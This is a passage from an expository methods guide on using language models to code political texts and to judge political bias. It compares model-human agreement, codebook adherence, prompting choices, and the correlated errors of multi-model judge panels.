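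The reference labels are a better explanation. Yang compared the models with "original annotations (coded by humans or supervised models)". A supervised model is a classifier trained on hand-coded examples, and it makes mistakes, so a language model's label can differ from the classifier's and be correct. Automated labels like these are common in political science. Of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues used, only three came with human labels for the same yes-or-no category. Several of the others had sorted their texts with topic models, which group texts by shared vocabulary, and the study of moral rhetoric had used a word list, whose results would often differ from a careful reader's judgment of what counts as moral language.

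The original coders may also have had information the models lacked. Published articles seldom include the full codebook, and human teams settle many questions in training that they never write down. When Yang's team coded some texts themselves as a robustness check, they first labeled the same 20 texts and reconciled their differences, according to Nakamura and colleagues. This is good practice for human coders, but it gives them rules the model never receives.

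The two sets of figures are also closer than they look. In the harder half of the Harvard studies, the models agreed with people at 0.29 to 0.44, which overlaps with Yang's range. An alpha of 0.35 seems poor when models are compared with a fixed set of labels, but on par with human coders when three people agree with each other at only 0.28. The labels are too unreliable to use in either case. In each project, the models also agreed more with the human labels on tasks where the models agreed more with each other.

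### Party positions and the effect of averaging

The highest agreement figures come from work on party manifestos. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 235 manifestos in 21 languages. For each of six issues, such as immigration, each model wrote a short English summary of the manifesto's position, and each model then scored all three summaries on a seven-point scale. Two runs, one with worked examples and one without, produced up to 18 scores for each manifesto and issue. The team compared the mean of these scores with the party's mean placement in surveys of country specialists.

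For most issues, the correlation with the specialists was between 0.87 and 0.92. This is about as high as it could go, because when the researchers randomly split the specialists into two groups, the correlation between the groups' averages was typically around 0.90.

These correlations look far better than an alpha of 0.61, but they describe averages. A standard formula from psychological testing, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the correlation between the averages of two groups of *k* raters:

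correlation of averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two individual raters. In the survey that the team split, the median party had 16 specialists, so each half had about eight. A correlation of 0.90 between the halves implies an r of about 0.53. Two individual specialists placing the same party would therefore agree only moderately, much like two coders labeling a single text.

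Averaging makes less difference for the models. Their individual scores already agreed with each other at about 0.90 or above on four of the six issues, so there was little random error to remove. Benoit and colleagues contrast this with the agreement among trained human coders, which was only 0.3 to 0.5 in an earlier experiment using the coding scheme of the Manifesto Project, a database of party programmes. But coders using that scheme label individual passages rather than score a summary of a whole document on one issue.

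A model's scores can also correlate highly with trusted scores and still be biased. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models scored student essays from an education experiment. A model's correlation with trusted scores did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimate of the experiment's effect.

In the manifesto study, the models agreed much less with the specialists on decentralization than on the other issues. Nearly every manifesto favours some decentralization, but the specialists placed parties across the whole scale. The surveys asked them to place each party based on everything they knew about it, not on a reading of its manifesto. The models may well have been right about the manifestos and the specialists right about the parties, in which case the low correlation does not reflect a coding error.

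Benoit and colleagues later reported that a repeat run after three months correlated above 0.95 with the first, and that three open-weight models gave consistent results. Correlation with the experts' own averages cannot support the claim in their summary's heading that models locate policy positions "Better Than Experts". Their evidence does support using models to place parties on a scale, which is easier than deciding whether a particular passage is extreme.

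### Explicit categories, inferred categories and rare labels

Models and people are both better at identifying a text's subject than at making a judgment about its writer. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) tested this with three tasks on German news: deciding whether an article was political, whether it dealt with a given issue such as inflation, and whether a paragraph supported or opposed a climate policy or protest movement. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old.

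| Task | Agreement among humans (alpha) | Models against human labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Political or not | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Issue | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Stance | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.64 |

Part of the fall in the models' scores comes from how the researchers calculated them. For the first two tasks, they kept only the texts on which the human coders agreed, which removed the hard cases. For the stance task, they kept all 264 paragraphs and used the majority label where there was one.

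The errors on the easier tasks are more surprising, because the coders had been unanimous about these texts. The models called too many articles political. About 14 percent of those that GPT-4o flagged were not political according to the coders. On issues, the models made the opposite mistake, missing 16 to 20 percent of the relevant articles while almost never flagging an irrelevant one. Ambiguity cannot explain these errors, since the coders all agreed. The models seem to have applied a different standard for what counts. A much smaller classifier, trained on examples of the coders' labels, beat all three models on the first task with a kappa of 0.81, presumably because it had learned the coders' standard. On stance, the same kind of classifier reached a kappa of only 0.43.

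Consistent differences between models and human coders matter more in political coding than random error. Puschmann and Meyer cite work by Rogers and Zhang in which models labeled social media posts about the Russia–Ukraine war neutral more often than human coders did. A model that labels doubtful cases neutral could match each human coder fairly well and still understate how much of the material takes a side. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting ambiguous texts both ways and reporting the range of results.

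The difference between explicit and inferred categories does not explain every result. The Harvard coders reached an alpha of only 0.22 on whether a newspaper paragraph was about enforcing a smoking ban, which seems a plain question of subject matter. Even an explicit category can have a vague boundary, and the codebook may not have made clear how much discussion of enforcement a paragraph needed, or whether describing a ban was enough.

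Rare labels lower the coefficients too. In four of the Harvard studies, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were "yes". The coders agreed on more than 85 percent of the texts in each study, but every alpha was below 0.45. The notes on Yang's project give the same reason for its low alpha despite high raw agreement.

A rare category can still have a high alpha. Negative campaigning has the highest alpha in the Harvard table, at 0.87, though the reported figures imply that only about one message in 20 was negative. The coders agreed on nearly all of those messages. They disagreed on about two of the 100 messages overall, but the estimate is fragile because one more disagreement would have lowered the alpha to about 0.80.

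### Which humans the models are compared with

A finding that models "outperform human coders" depends heavily on who the humans were. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2025), an early paper that attracted attention, tested whether GPT-4 could name a politician's party from a single tweet. GPT-4 was right 93.4 percent of the time in the United States and beat both experts and crowd workers across 11 countries. The model is now several generations old, and the result is not good evidence about contested labels. Törnberg could measure accuracy directly because a politician's party is a matter of public record, but there is no such record of whether an answer is one-sided.

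Crowd workers and outsourced coders are usually easy for models to beat. On the easier half of the 20 texts that the specialists also coded, the models matched the specialists 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the crowd workers. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues found that models came closer to expert labels than outsourced coders did on five tasks with Spanish news articles, including identifying political criticism. A research team that would otherwise have hired such coders may well get better labels from a model, though trained coders are harder to beat.

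Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, used a stronger comparison. They asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or would not date a supporter of the other party. The answers averaged 15 words. The two researchers coded every answer using 15 codes and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they coded a respondent willing to date a Republican "as long as they have common sense" as willing on a non-political condition. Two master's students and eight models then applied the same instructions, which were about two pages long.

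The students agreed with the researchers' labels at kappas of 0.65 and 0.66, and with each other at 0.60. Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.72 against the researchers' labels and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.71, while GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, among the cheapest models, did considerably worse than the students. The models were less accurate on the 44 percent of answers where at least one student disagreed with the researchers' labels. Adding 200 coded examples to the instructions improved every model except GPT-5 nano, but the students were not given such examples.

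The best models therefore reproduced the researchers' reading of the answers better than two graduate students did, which is useful to researchers who want to extend their own coding to more texts. As in the Washington Post's test, the result is weaker evidence that other people would share that reading, because the two researchers settled the reference labels between themselves. If both had misread a type of conservative or liberal answer, a model would have scored higher by misreading it the same way.

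Training people does not guarantee agreement either, and the task seems to matter at least as much as the coder. The German coders worked from detailed instructions and reached 0.83 on whether an article was political, but no more than 0.62 on stance. The trained coders in the Manifesto Project experiment did worse than the untrained doctoral students did on the students' easier categories.

### The human-to-human standard

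*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) proposes that a model's coding should differ from human coding no more than two independent human codings differ from each other, and that the model's labels should lead to the same conclusions about the question under study as human labels do. If people disagree this much, it makes little sense to expect a model to match one set of human labels perfectly.

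One study compared human and model coding of messages that participants had sent each other in three economics experiments, on leadership, promises and bargaining. Three new research assistants per experiment recoded the messages, and so did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. The models' answer was the label that most of them chose. The models' labels agreed with the new assistants' at an average kappa of 0.750, while the new assistants' labels agreed with the original ones at 0.682. By this measure, replacing human coders with models changed the data no more than replacing them with other people did.

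This is a fairer test than comparison with a single set of human labels, because it doesn't count every disagreement as the model's mistake. It would also have put Yang's low alphas in context. But the test is easier to pass when the human coders are less reliable. On emotive rhetoric, where the Harvard coders agreed no better than chance, random labels would pass. A model should therefore have to match the humans and also meet an absolute minimum, such as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667.

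The comparison is also fair only if all the coders work under the same conditions. In the economics study, the models and the new assistants worked from the same materials, but the original coding had used different instructions and sometimes a different number of coders. Those differences probably account for some of the disagreement between the two human codings, which made the test easier for the models to pass.

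Models can agree well with human coders on average and still fail badly in single categories. In one category of leaders' messages, the models assigned the label to 45 percent of messages and the human assistants to 19 percent. In another, on a type of bargaining coalition, the models assigned the label to about 20 percent of conversations and the assistants to 40 percent. The participants had developed shorthand that only the assistants understood. When the researchers explained the terms in the instructions, agreement on the worst category became substantial. Political writing is also full of shorthand, including slogans and coded insults that mean little to outsiders, so a model that does well on average may still mislabel a particular group's language.

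Baranski and colleagues also show by simulation that a model can pass the agreement test and still be a worse coder than the humans. They assume an assistant who finds the true label 90 percent of the time and a model that imitates the assistant, matching 82 percent of the assistant's labels. A second, equally accurate assistant also agrees with the first 82 percent of the time, so the model looks as good as a person. But the model repeats many of the first assistant's mistakes and adds its own, so it finds the true label only 75.6 percent of the time. In more than a third of the simulated data sets that passed the agreement test, the model's labels and the assistant's led to different conclusions about whether an effect was statistically significant.

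In political coding, the direction of disagreements matters as much as their number. Suppose two human teams check the same 1,000 answers for bias against conservatives and disagree on 100, with each team flagging 50 that the other passes. Both teams report the same number of biased answers. A model might also disagree with the first team on 100 answers, but always by passing an answer that the team flagged. Its percent agreement with the first team is the same as the second team's, but it reports 100 fewer biased answers. A researcher who compares model-human agreement with agreement between humans should therefore count the disagreements in each direction, separately for material that favours the left and material that favours the right.

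## The codebook: whether a judge follows the written rule

Coders agree more when the rules are clear, as Nakamura and colleagues found when they rewrote a vague codebook. But a clear rule only helps if the coder applies it. A language model has learned from its training data what people usually mean by "protest", "extremism" or "bias", and it may keep using that meaning even when the codebook defines the word differently.

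### Writing an entry for a sensitive category

In *Codebook LLMs* (2025), Halterman and Keith propose a format for codebook entries that suits both people and models. Each entry has a label, a short definition, clarifications of what the category includes and excludes, and examples of texts that do and don't fit. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, for instance, "riot" does not apply if one of the groups involved is a police force. Törnberg's *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) adds instructions for ambiguous cases.

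An entry for "delegitimizes a political opponent" might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | The writer denies that a politician, party or group of voters is entitled to take part in politics on the same terms as everyone else. |
| Include | Claims that an opponent's supporters should not be allowed to vote, that a party should be banned for its views, or that an elected official does not rightfully hold office. |
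| Exclude | Attacks on an opponent's competence, honesty or policies, however harsh. Calls to vote someone out. Calls to punish a particular person for a specific act. |
| Positive example | "People who think like that shouldn't get a ballot." |
| Negative example | "She's the worst governor we've ever had, and she lies every time she speaks." |
| Mixed cases | Code "yes" if any sentence fits the definition, even if the rest is ordinary criticism. Count a quotation only if the writer endorses it. Code "unclear" if the text does not show who the opponent is. |

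The written rule settles some cases quickly. For example, "These people have no business deciding who runs our country" is coded "unclear" unless the surrounding text shows who "these people" are. The codebook entry doesn't fully cover other cases.

An invented post reads, "The senator took money from a foreign government. Throw him out and never let him run for anything again." The writer wants to punish a particular person for a specific act, which the entry excludes. But a lifetime ban also denies the senator's right to run for office, which fits the definition. Two careful coders could disagree because the entry doesn't establish which rule takes precedence. The researcher could add that the exclusion applies whenever the writer's reason is something the person did, rather than who the person is or what the person believes. The post would then be coded "no". Another researcher might decide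 the opposite, since accusing opponents of treason is a common way to delegitimize them.

A second post reads, "Not my president. He only won because they kept people from voting." The slogan alone might express only dislike, but in the second sentence the writer claims that the president does not rightfully hold office, so the label is "yes". A coder who believes the accusation may see a factual complaint about an election and choose "no". The entry therefore also needs a rule that coders should ignore whether they think the claim is true. It would also help to print this post as an example beside its counterpart from the other side, "He only won because of illegal votes", with the same label on both.

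### Rules that coders learn in training

Human teams often settle such cases in training and never write the answer down. *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement. After these rounds, the coders share habits they picked up from feedback and from arguing over hard cases.

The codebook for Tom Hunter's 2025 study of credit claiming in the European Union divides statements about the results of European Council summits into four categories: credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and descriptive. After several rounds of training and revision, Hunter's coders reached an alpha of 0.78. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) reports that independent coders who applied the published codebook reached only about 0.43, a figure it takes from the project by Yang, Wang,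 Zhou and Xu. By Krippendorff's thresholds, an alpha of 0.78 supports tentative conclusions and one of 0.43 is too low to use.

Training may not explain the whole gap, since the outsiders may also have known less about EU politics. Even so, 0.43 is the better estimate of how well the written rules work on their own, and a model gets only the written rules.

Tai and Li audited the codebook and found that two of its instructions conflict. The "descriptive" category covers statements that assign no credit or blame, and a clarification adds statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something. Elsewhere, coders are allowed to count credit for future actions as well as past ones. A politician who said "Europe must build on what our government won at this summit" would therefore fit two categories. Hunter's coders may well have agreed on how to code such statements, but outsiders had to guess.

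The remedy is to write the habits down. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) had coders judge how close or distant climate change seems in European Parliament speeches. They used practice rounds to find recurring disagreements, wrote examples to clarify them, and then froze the codebook. When they later tested models with examples, they used the same ones the human coders had seen.

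### The definition and the everyday meaning

Halterman and Keith use labor strikes to show how a model could depart from a codebook. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, excludes strikes from its definition of protest, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, includes them. A model that learned the word "protest" from texts that treat strikes as protests might count them under both codebooks. Its labels would look sensible, but they would not measure protest as the Consortium defines it.

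Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of whether models follow the definition and ran them on four open-weight models. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which anyone can download. Three of the four did well on the easiest tests, such as naming the category for a definition copied word for word from the codebook. All four changed some of their labels when the researchers listed the categories in a different order.

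In a harder test, the researchers added an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook, for example that a category does not apply if the document mentions elephants, and inserted mentions of elephants into some documents. A coder who follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the exclusion and the mention are present. The two models tested this way did poorly.

The researchers then changed the category names. In one version they replaced the names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1", so the models had to rely on the definitions. In another they swapped the names, so the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". Both models did worse in each version than with the original names.

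Another result suggests that the definitions did little. Halterman and Keith scored one model, Mistral-7B, by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of texts the model put in a category that belong there with the share of the category's texts that it found. The model scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.20 with only the category names and definitions, and 0.29 with the names alone. Its individual mistakes fit this pattern. For example, it coded a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category.

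Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the swap on a larger scale and counted how often models chose the label that fit its original meaning and how often the one that fit the supplied definition. On reports of US protests, Mistral-7B followed the original meaning 56 percent of the time and the supplied definition 11 percent of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times larger, the figures were 57 and 25 percent on a smaller sample.

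These tests are harsh, and a person told to call every march a "riot" would sometimes slip too. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* that they did not give human coders their version of the test. They used four small open-weight models and a codebook for news events in which the label depends on fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding.

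When He and colleagues swapped the names, F1 was between 0.06 and 0.19. But their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models had conflicting instructions, and the low scores do not prove that familiar meanings caused the errors. With meaningless names, models scored 0.52 to 0.63 when given the definitions and 0.15 when given only labeled examples. Leftover names may have helped here, but the models do seem to use a definition when the name gives no clue. They have more trouble when the name's familiar meaning conflicts with the definition, as it usually does for a word like "bias".

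The same study also shows that an overall score can miss large changes in individual labels. Adding short definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases to the codebook raised the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.63. Reversing the order of the entries in this expanded codebook changed 21 percent of the labels, but accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625 because the new errors nearly offset the new corrections.

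### Concepts that models bring with them

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured nine models' own concepts of toxicity by asking each model to explain what makes content toxic. They then computed how similar each explanation was to the definitions behind six collections of online comments. Models whose explanation was closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for how hard each collection was.

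Better instructions corrected only some of the mistakes. When a model mislabeled a comment given just the category name, adding the definition, examples or an automatically improved prompt corrected the label 35 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of the time if the model had reported more than 90 percent confidence in its first answer. Some of the remaining errors may be faulty reference labels, because people also disagree about toxicity.

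The models did respond to the definitions, however. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong collection, the models flagged fewer comments if it was narrow and more if it was broad. Their average reported confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent in every case, so it did not reveal that the definition was wrong. Accuracy was not a reliable sign either, because one of the wrong definitions produced slightly more accurate labels than the right one (82.6 percent against 82.0).

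Toxicity is not a measure of political stance, and all the models in these experiments are well behind current ones. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, on a more realistic problem. They had each model code the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. For comparison, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules.

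Switching to a competing definition of protest changed 40 to 47 percent of the labels, while rewording a definition changed 6 to 12 percent. Gemma counted 9 percent of the texts as protests under the narrowest definition and 69 percent under the broadest. For all six concepts and all three models, switching definitions changed more labels than rewording them did.

One test case is Halterman and Keith's problem of whether strikes count as protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of a protest includes pickets by striking workers, but its 2024 definition excludes them. All three models coded a report of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike as a protest under the 2021 definition but not under the 2024 one, where they all cited the new exclusion. This is good evidence that newer models can apply a written rule even when it departs from a word's everyday meaning.

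Language models do not always follow the written definitions. Two of the definitions of assassination differ only in that the stricter one requires the victim to die, so every text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Yet models did not accept under the looser definition 5 to 10 percent of the texts they had accepted under the stricter one. Identifying these mistakes requires no human labels. For hate speech, competing definitions changed only 3 to 5 percent of labels, but this is weak evidence of whether the models followed them, because the models found hate speech in at most 3.3 percent of the texts under any definition.

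### When examples outweigh the rule

Researchers often try to improve a model coder by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on texts that people have labeled. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. But a model's score can also rise because it has learned the labelers' habits, without following the codebook any more closely.

Mishra and colleagues separated the two explanations by fine-tuning two models on three sets of political texts and then attaching the definitions to different names. In all six combinations, fine-tuning made the models apply the original meanings more often. It reliably improved their use of the new definitions in only one combination, by two percentage points.

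Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. Mistral-7B largely followed the examples when their labels didn't match those in the definitions. When the researchers gave every definition a new name but left the old labels on the examples, the model's average F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. After they relabeled the examples to match, the average was between 0.49 and 0.70.

A researcher who revises a rule must therefore revise its examples too. Suppose the "delegitimizes" entry once listed "Lock him up for taking bribes" as a positive example, and the researcher later added the exclusion for punishing specific acts but left the example in. The judge might keep flagging such posts despite the exclusion.

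### Model choice and prompting advice

Much of the popular advice on choosing a model and wording the instructions is unreliable. McLaren and colleagues tested six open-weight models on four tasks, and a different model performed best on each. Llama 3.1 was best at judging how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, Qwen 3 at coding the climate speeches, DeepSeek R1 at judging the tone of economic news, and GPT OSS at classifying New Zealand parliamentary speeches by topic.

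Larger models were not consistently better. GPT OSS, which at 20 billion parameters was the smallest of the six models, tied for the best average, while two models with at least 70 billion did worst. Within the DeepSeek family, the version with 8 billion parameters beat all the larger ones, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the DeepSeek versions come from two different base models.

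Two common prompting techniques, telling the model that it is an expert political scientist and having it reason step by step before it answers, also improved some results and worsened others. Giving the model examples did not always help either. McLaren and colleagues conclude that the effect of any one choice depends mostly on the others, so a prompt that helps one model on one task may harm another model or another task. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025. Current models may be less erratic, but researchers would need to test them on the task at hand before assuming so.

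Kravets-Meinke and colleagues reviewed the literature and found mixed evidence on whether including examples in a prompt helps. They suggest asking the model for step-by-step explanations while drafting a prompt, since these can reveal weak instructions. In experiments by He and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered the average F1 from 0.63 to 0.48, although it slightly raised accuracy on a smaller sample.

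Kravets-Meinke and colleagues also advise against copying the codebook into the prompt, because models handle a different structure better. But a rewritten rule may differ slightly in meaning, in which case the human coders and the model are not following the same codebook. They also recommend giving the model one text at a time. Mamaev and colleagues instead sent Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 short claims at once and asked which were fake news. The model tended to give every claim in a batch the same label, and when they repeated one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

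With so many defensible choices, a researcher who tries dozens of prompts can end up with one that favours a preferred conclusion. McLaren and colleagues recommend freezing the instructions first, comparing models and prompts on a human-coded sample, and keeping a separate sample for the final check if the prompt has changed along the way. Törnberg warns that a prompt suits the model it was written for, so a company that upgrades its judge needs to repeat the check even if the rubric stays the same.

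### Testing whether a judge follows a grading rubric

A grading rubric for political bias is a codebook, and a judge can agree with the reference labels without following it. Suppose the rubric and the everyday meaning of "biased" lead to the same label for 950 of 1,000 answers. A judge that ignored the rubric and used the everyday meaning would still agree 95 percent of the time with reference labels that apply the rubric correctly. Its 50 errors would all be on answers where the rubric and the everyday meaning lead to different labels, which are the cases that most need a written rule.

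OpenAI's rubric has a rule of this kind, an exception for users who ask for only one side. A judge that used the everyday meaning of "one-sided" would penalize a model for arguing for gun control at a user's request. If few of the test prompts ask for one side, this error would barely change the overall score. Claude and GPT-5 may have disagreed when applying Anthropic's rubric for a similar reason, since GPT-5 sometimes passed polite, neutral non-answers, which are even-handed in the ordinary sense.

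An evaluator can test whether a judge follows a written rule by using pairs of cases that differ only in the fact on which the rule depends. For OpenAI's rule, the evaluator could present the same argument for gun control as the answer to a neutral question and as the answer to a request for that argument. A judge that follows the rubric will flag only the first. If the evaluator then deletes the exception for requested arguments, the judge should flag both. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning should not change any labels. If deleting the exception makes no difference, the judge was not using it, even if its labels closely match the human ones.

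## Settling disagreements: panels, adjudicators and audits

Coders who follow the same clear codebook will still disagree about some texts, and a researcher usually needs one final label for each. Content analysts use the term "adjudication" for the procedure for choosing that label. Adjudication comes after the reliability test and cannot replace it.

### Reliability before discussion

The researcher computes agreement from the labels that coders assigned alone, and only then does anyone discuss the disagreements.

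Suppose two coders disagree on 20 of 100 answers and discuss each one until they agree on a label. They now agree on all 100, but this kind of discussion would produce full agreement with almost any codebook. The figure to publish is still 80 percent, along with the kappa or alpha for the labels they chose before the discussion.

Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, quotes Krippendorff's remark that a majority vote among three or more coders "does not affect the measured reliability". The final labels may well be better than any one coder's, but to show that others could reproduce them, the researcher would need a second panel to code the same texts and vote.

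Discussion can also produce labels that are worse than they seem. Halpin warns that a junior coder may defer to a senior one, or that coders may trade concessions to finish the work. The suggested remedy is an adjudicator who knows the subject but did not code the texts. The adjudicator asks the coders to explain their choices, settles on a rule that outsiders could apply, and logs every change to the codebook with its date and reason. Lombard and colleagues avoided discussion in their study of 200 articles. Two of them had both coded 128 of the articles, so they split those at random into two groups and used one coder's labels for the first group and the other's for the second. This does not correct errors, but it keeps one coder's habits from dominating the data.

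According to Halpin, Krippendorff would bring in a new coder to retest a revised category that had fallen below the threshold, because the original coders have already argued about the texts. If a category keeps failing, the researcher can merge it with a neighbouring one, drop it, or publish it with a warning that the labels are unreliable. Merging can raise agreement but leave the original question unanswered. If coders cannot tell "one-sided" answers from "incomplete" ones, a combined category may be reliable but no longer measures bias. Some researchers let 5 percent of their codes miss the threshold, which would be a poor rule for a bias evaluation if the main result depended on the failing code.

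The same order of steps works for model judges. Each judge should label the answers without seeing another judge's verdict or explanation, and the evaluator should publish the agreement between those first labels. People can then review the cases where the judges disagree. One team did this by hand for 12 disagreements when it applied Anthropic's rubric in 16 languages.

### What a majority vote adds

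Many evaluators let several judges vote instead of using a human adjudicator. The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

Suppose three judges are each right about 80 percent of answers, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

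0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6 percent. But accuracy stays at 80 percent if the judges always err on the same answers, because the majority is then wrong whenever any one of them is.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all three judges give the same answer on a share *c* of the items and answer independently on the rest, so the majority's accuracy is 0.8 × c + 0.896 × (1 − c). The share *c* is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. At a correlation of 0.56, voting raises accuracy from 80 to 84.2 percent, less than half the 9.6-point gain from fully independent judges.

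A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges at 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 1.8 here.

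### How often models make the same mistakes

Recent studies have found that these correlations are high, even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

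Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Its majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote. On two similar tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

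Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones on these tasks. That probably overstates how independent human coders are, because it treats them as interchangeable, and a real team may share a background or a political outlook.

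Unanimous verdicts were more accurate than split ones, but 9.1 percent of them were still wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items. The reported figures work out to about 280 panel errors in all, roughly 250 of them on items where the judges split. A person who reviewed only the split items could have caught most of the errors, but would have had to read two thirds of the material and would still have missed about 29 errors among the unanimous verdicts. An evaluator should have people check a random sample of those verdicts too.

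Newer judges are more accurate, but they share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers, using 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 300 pairs from a set about safety:

| Judges | Test | Average accuracy of one judge | Majority accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
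| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| | Safety | 71% | 68.0% | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Five small open-weight models | RewardBench | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| | Safety | 65% | 69.0% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Six frontier models with the five small ones | RewardBench | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| | Safety | 67% | 71.3% | 0.25 | 3.1 |

On the safety pairs, a majority vote of the three strongest judges did worse than those judges did individually, on average. This can happen when two judges often make the same mistake and outvote a third, which is right. Adding small models to a panel of frontier models made the errors more independent, which helped on the safety pairs, but on RewardBench the mixed panel was still less accurate than the three strong judges alone.

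Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since every good judge will be marked wrong on a mislabeled pair. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found that the correlation among the small models hardly changed. But those models were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels would matter much more for judges that are wrong on only 8 percent of pairs.

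Correlated errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges each grade 100 pairs, an evaluator might treat their votes as 1,000 separate observations. More judges can make each answer's label more accurate, but they don't add answers to the test. When Hossain and colleagues treated votes as separate observations in repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, they found a significant difference in 79 percent of the samples, compared with 52 percent when they counted each pair once.

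None of these tests used political coding, but Tai and Li found a similar overlap when two models coded news reports about violence in Pakistan. Among 50 reports that the reference labels called assassinations, Llama 3.3 70B put 9 under "other" and Gemma 4 31B put 14 there. Eight reports were on both lists, compared with the two or three expected if the errors were unrelated. The models came from different companies but used the same codebook, and its definition of assassination contributed to the errors. A third judge using that definition might well have made the same mistakes.

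### ContentBench's model jury

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, requires unanimous agreement, not just a majority. The benchmark, ContentBench, contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, and coders must label each as praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a procedural remark. A post is included only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 independently give it the same label.

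The jury was unanimous on 500 of the 518 candidates for the main half of the benchmark. That rate may not hold for ordinary posts, because GPT-5 and Gemini wrote each candidate to fit a given category and were told to make it easy for a human reader to interpret. Haman then looked over all 1,000 posts with their labels. A reader who knows the proposed label is more likely to accept it, so this check can catch obvious mistakes but does not measure agreement with a human coder.

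The benchmark is useful for finding weak coders. Across 59 mostly inexpensive models, the average model recognized only 52 percent of the sarcastic posts in the main half, while the best matched the jury on more than 99 percent of the whole benchmark. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognized 4 percent of the posts in a harder, all-sarcastic set. This is a good reason not to use it on political posts, where sarcasm is common.

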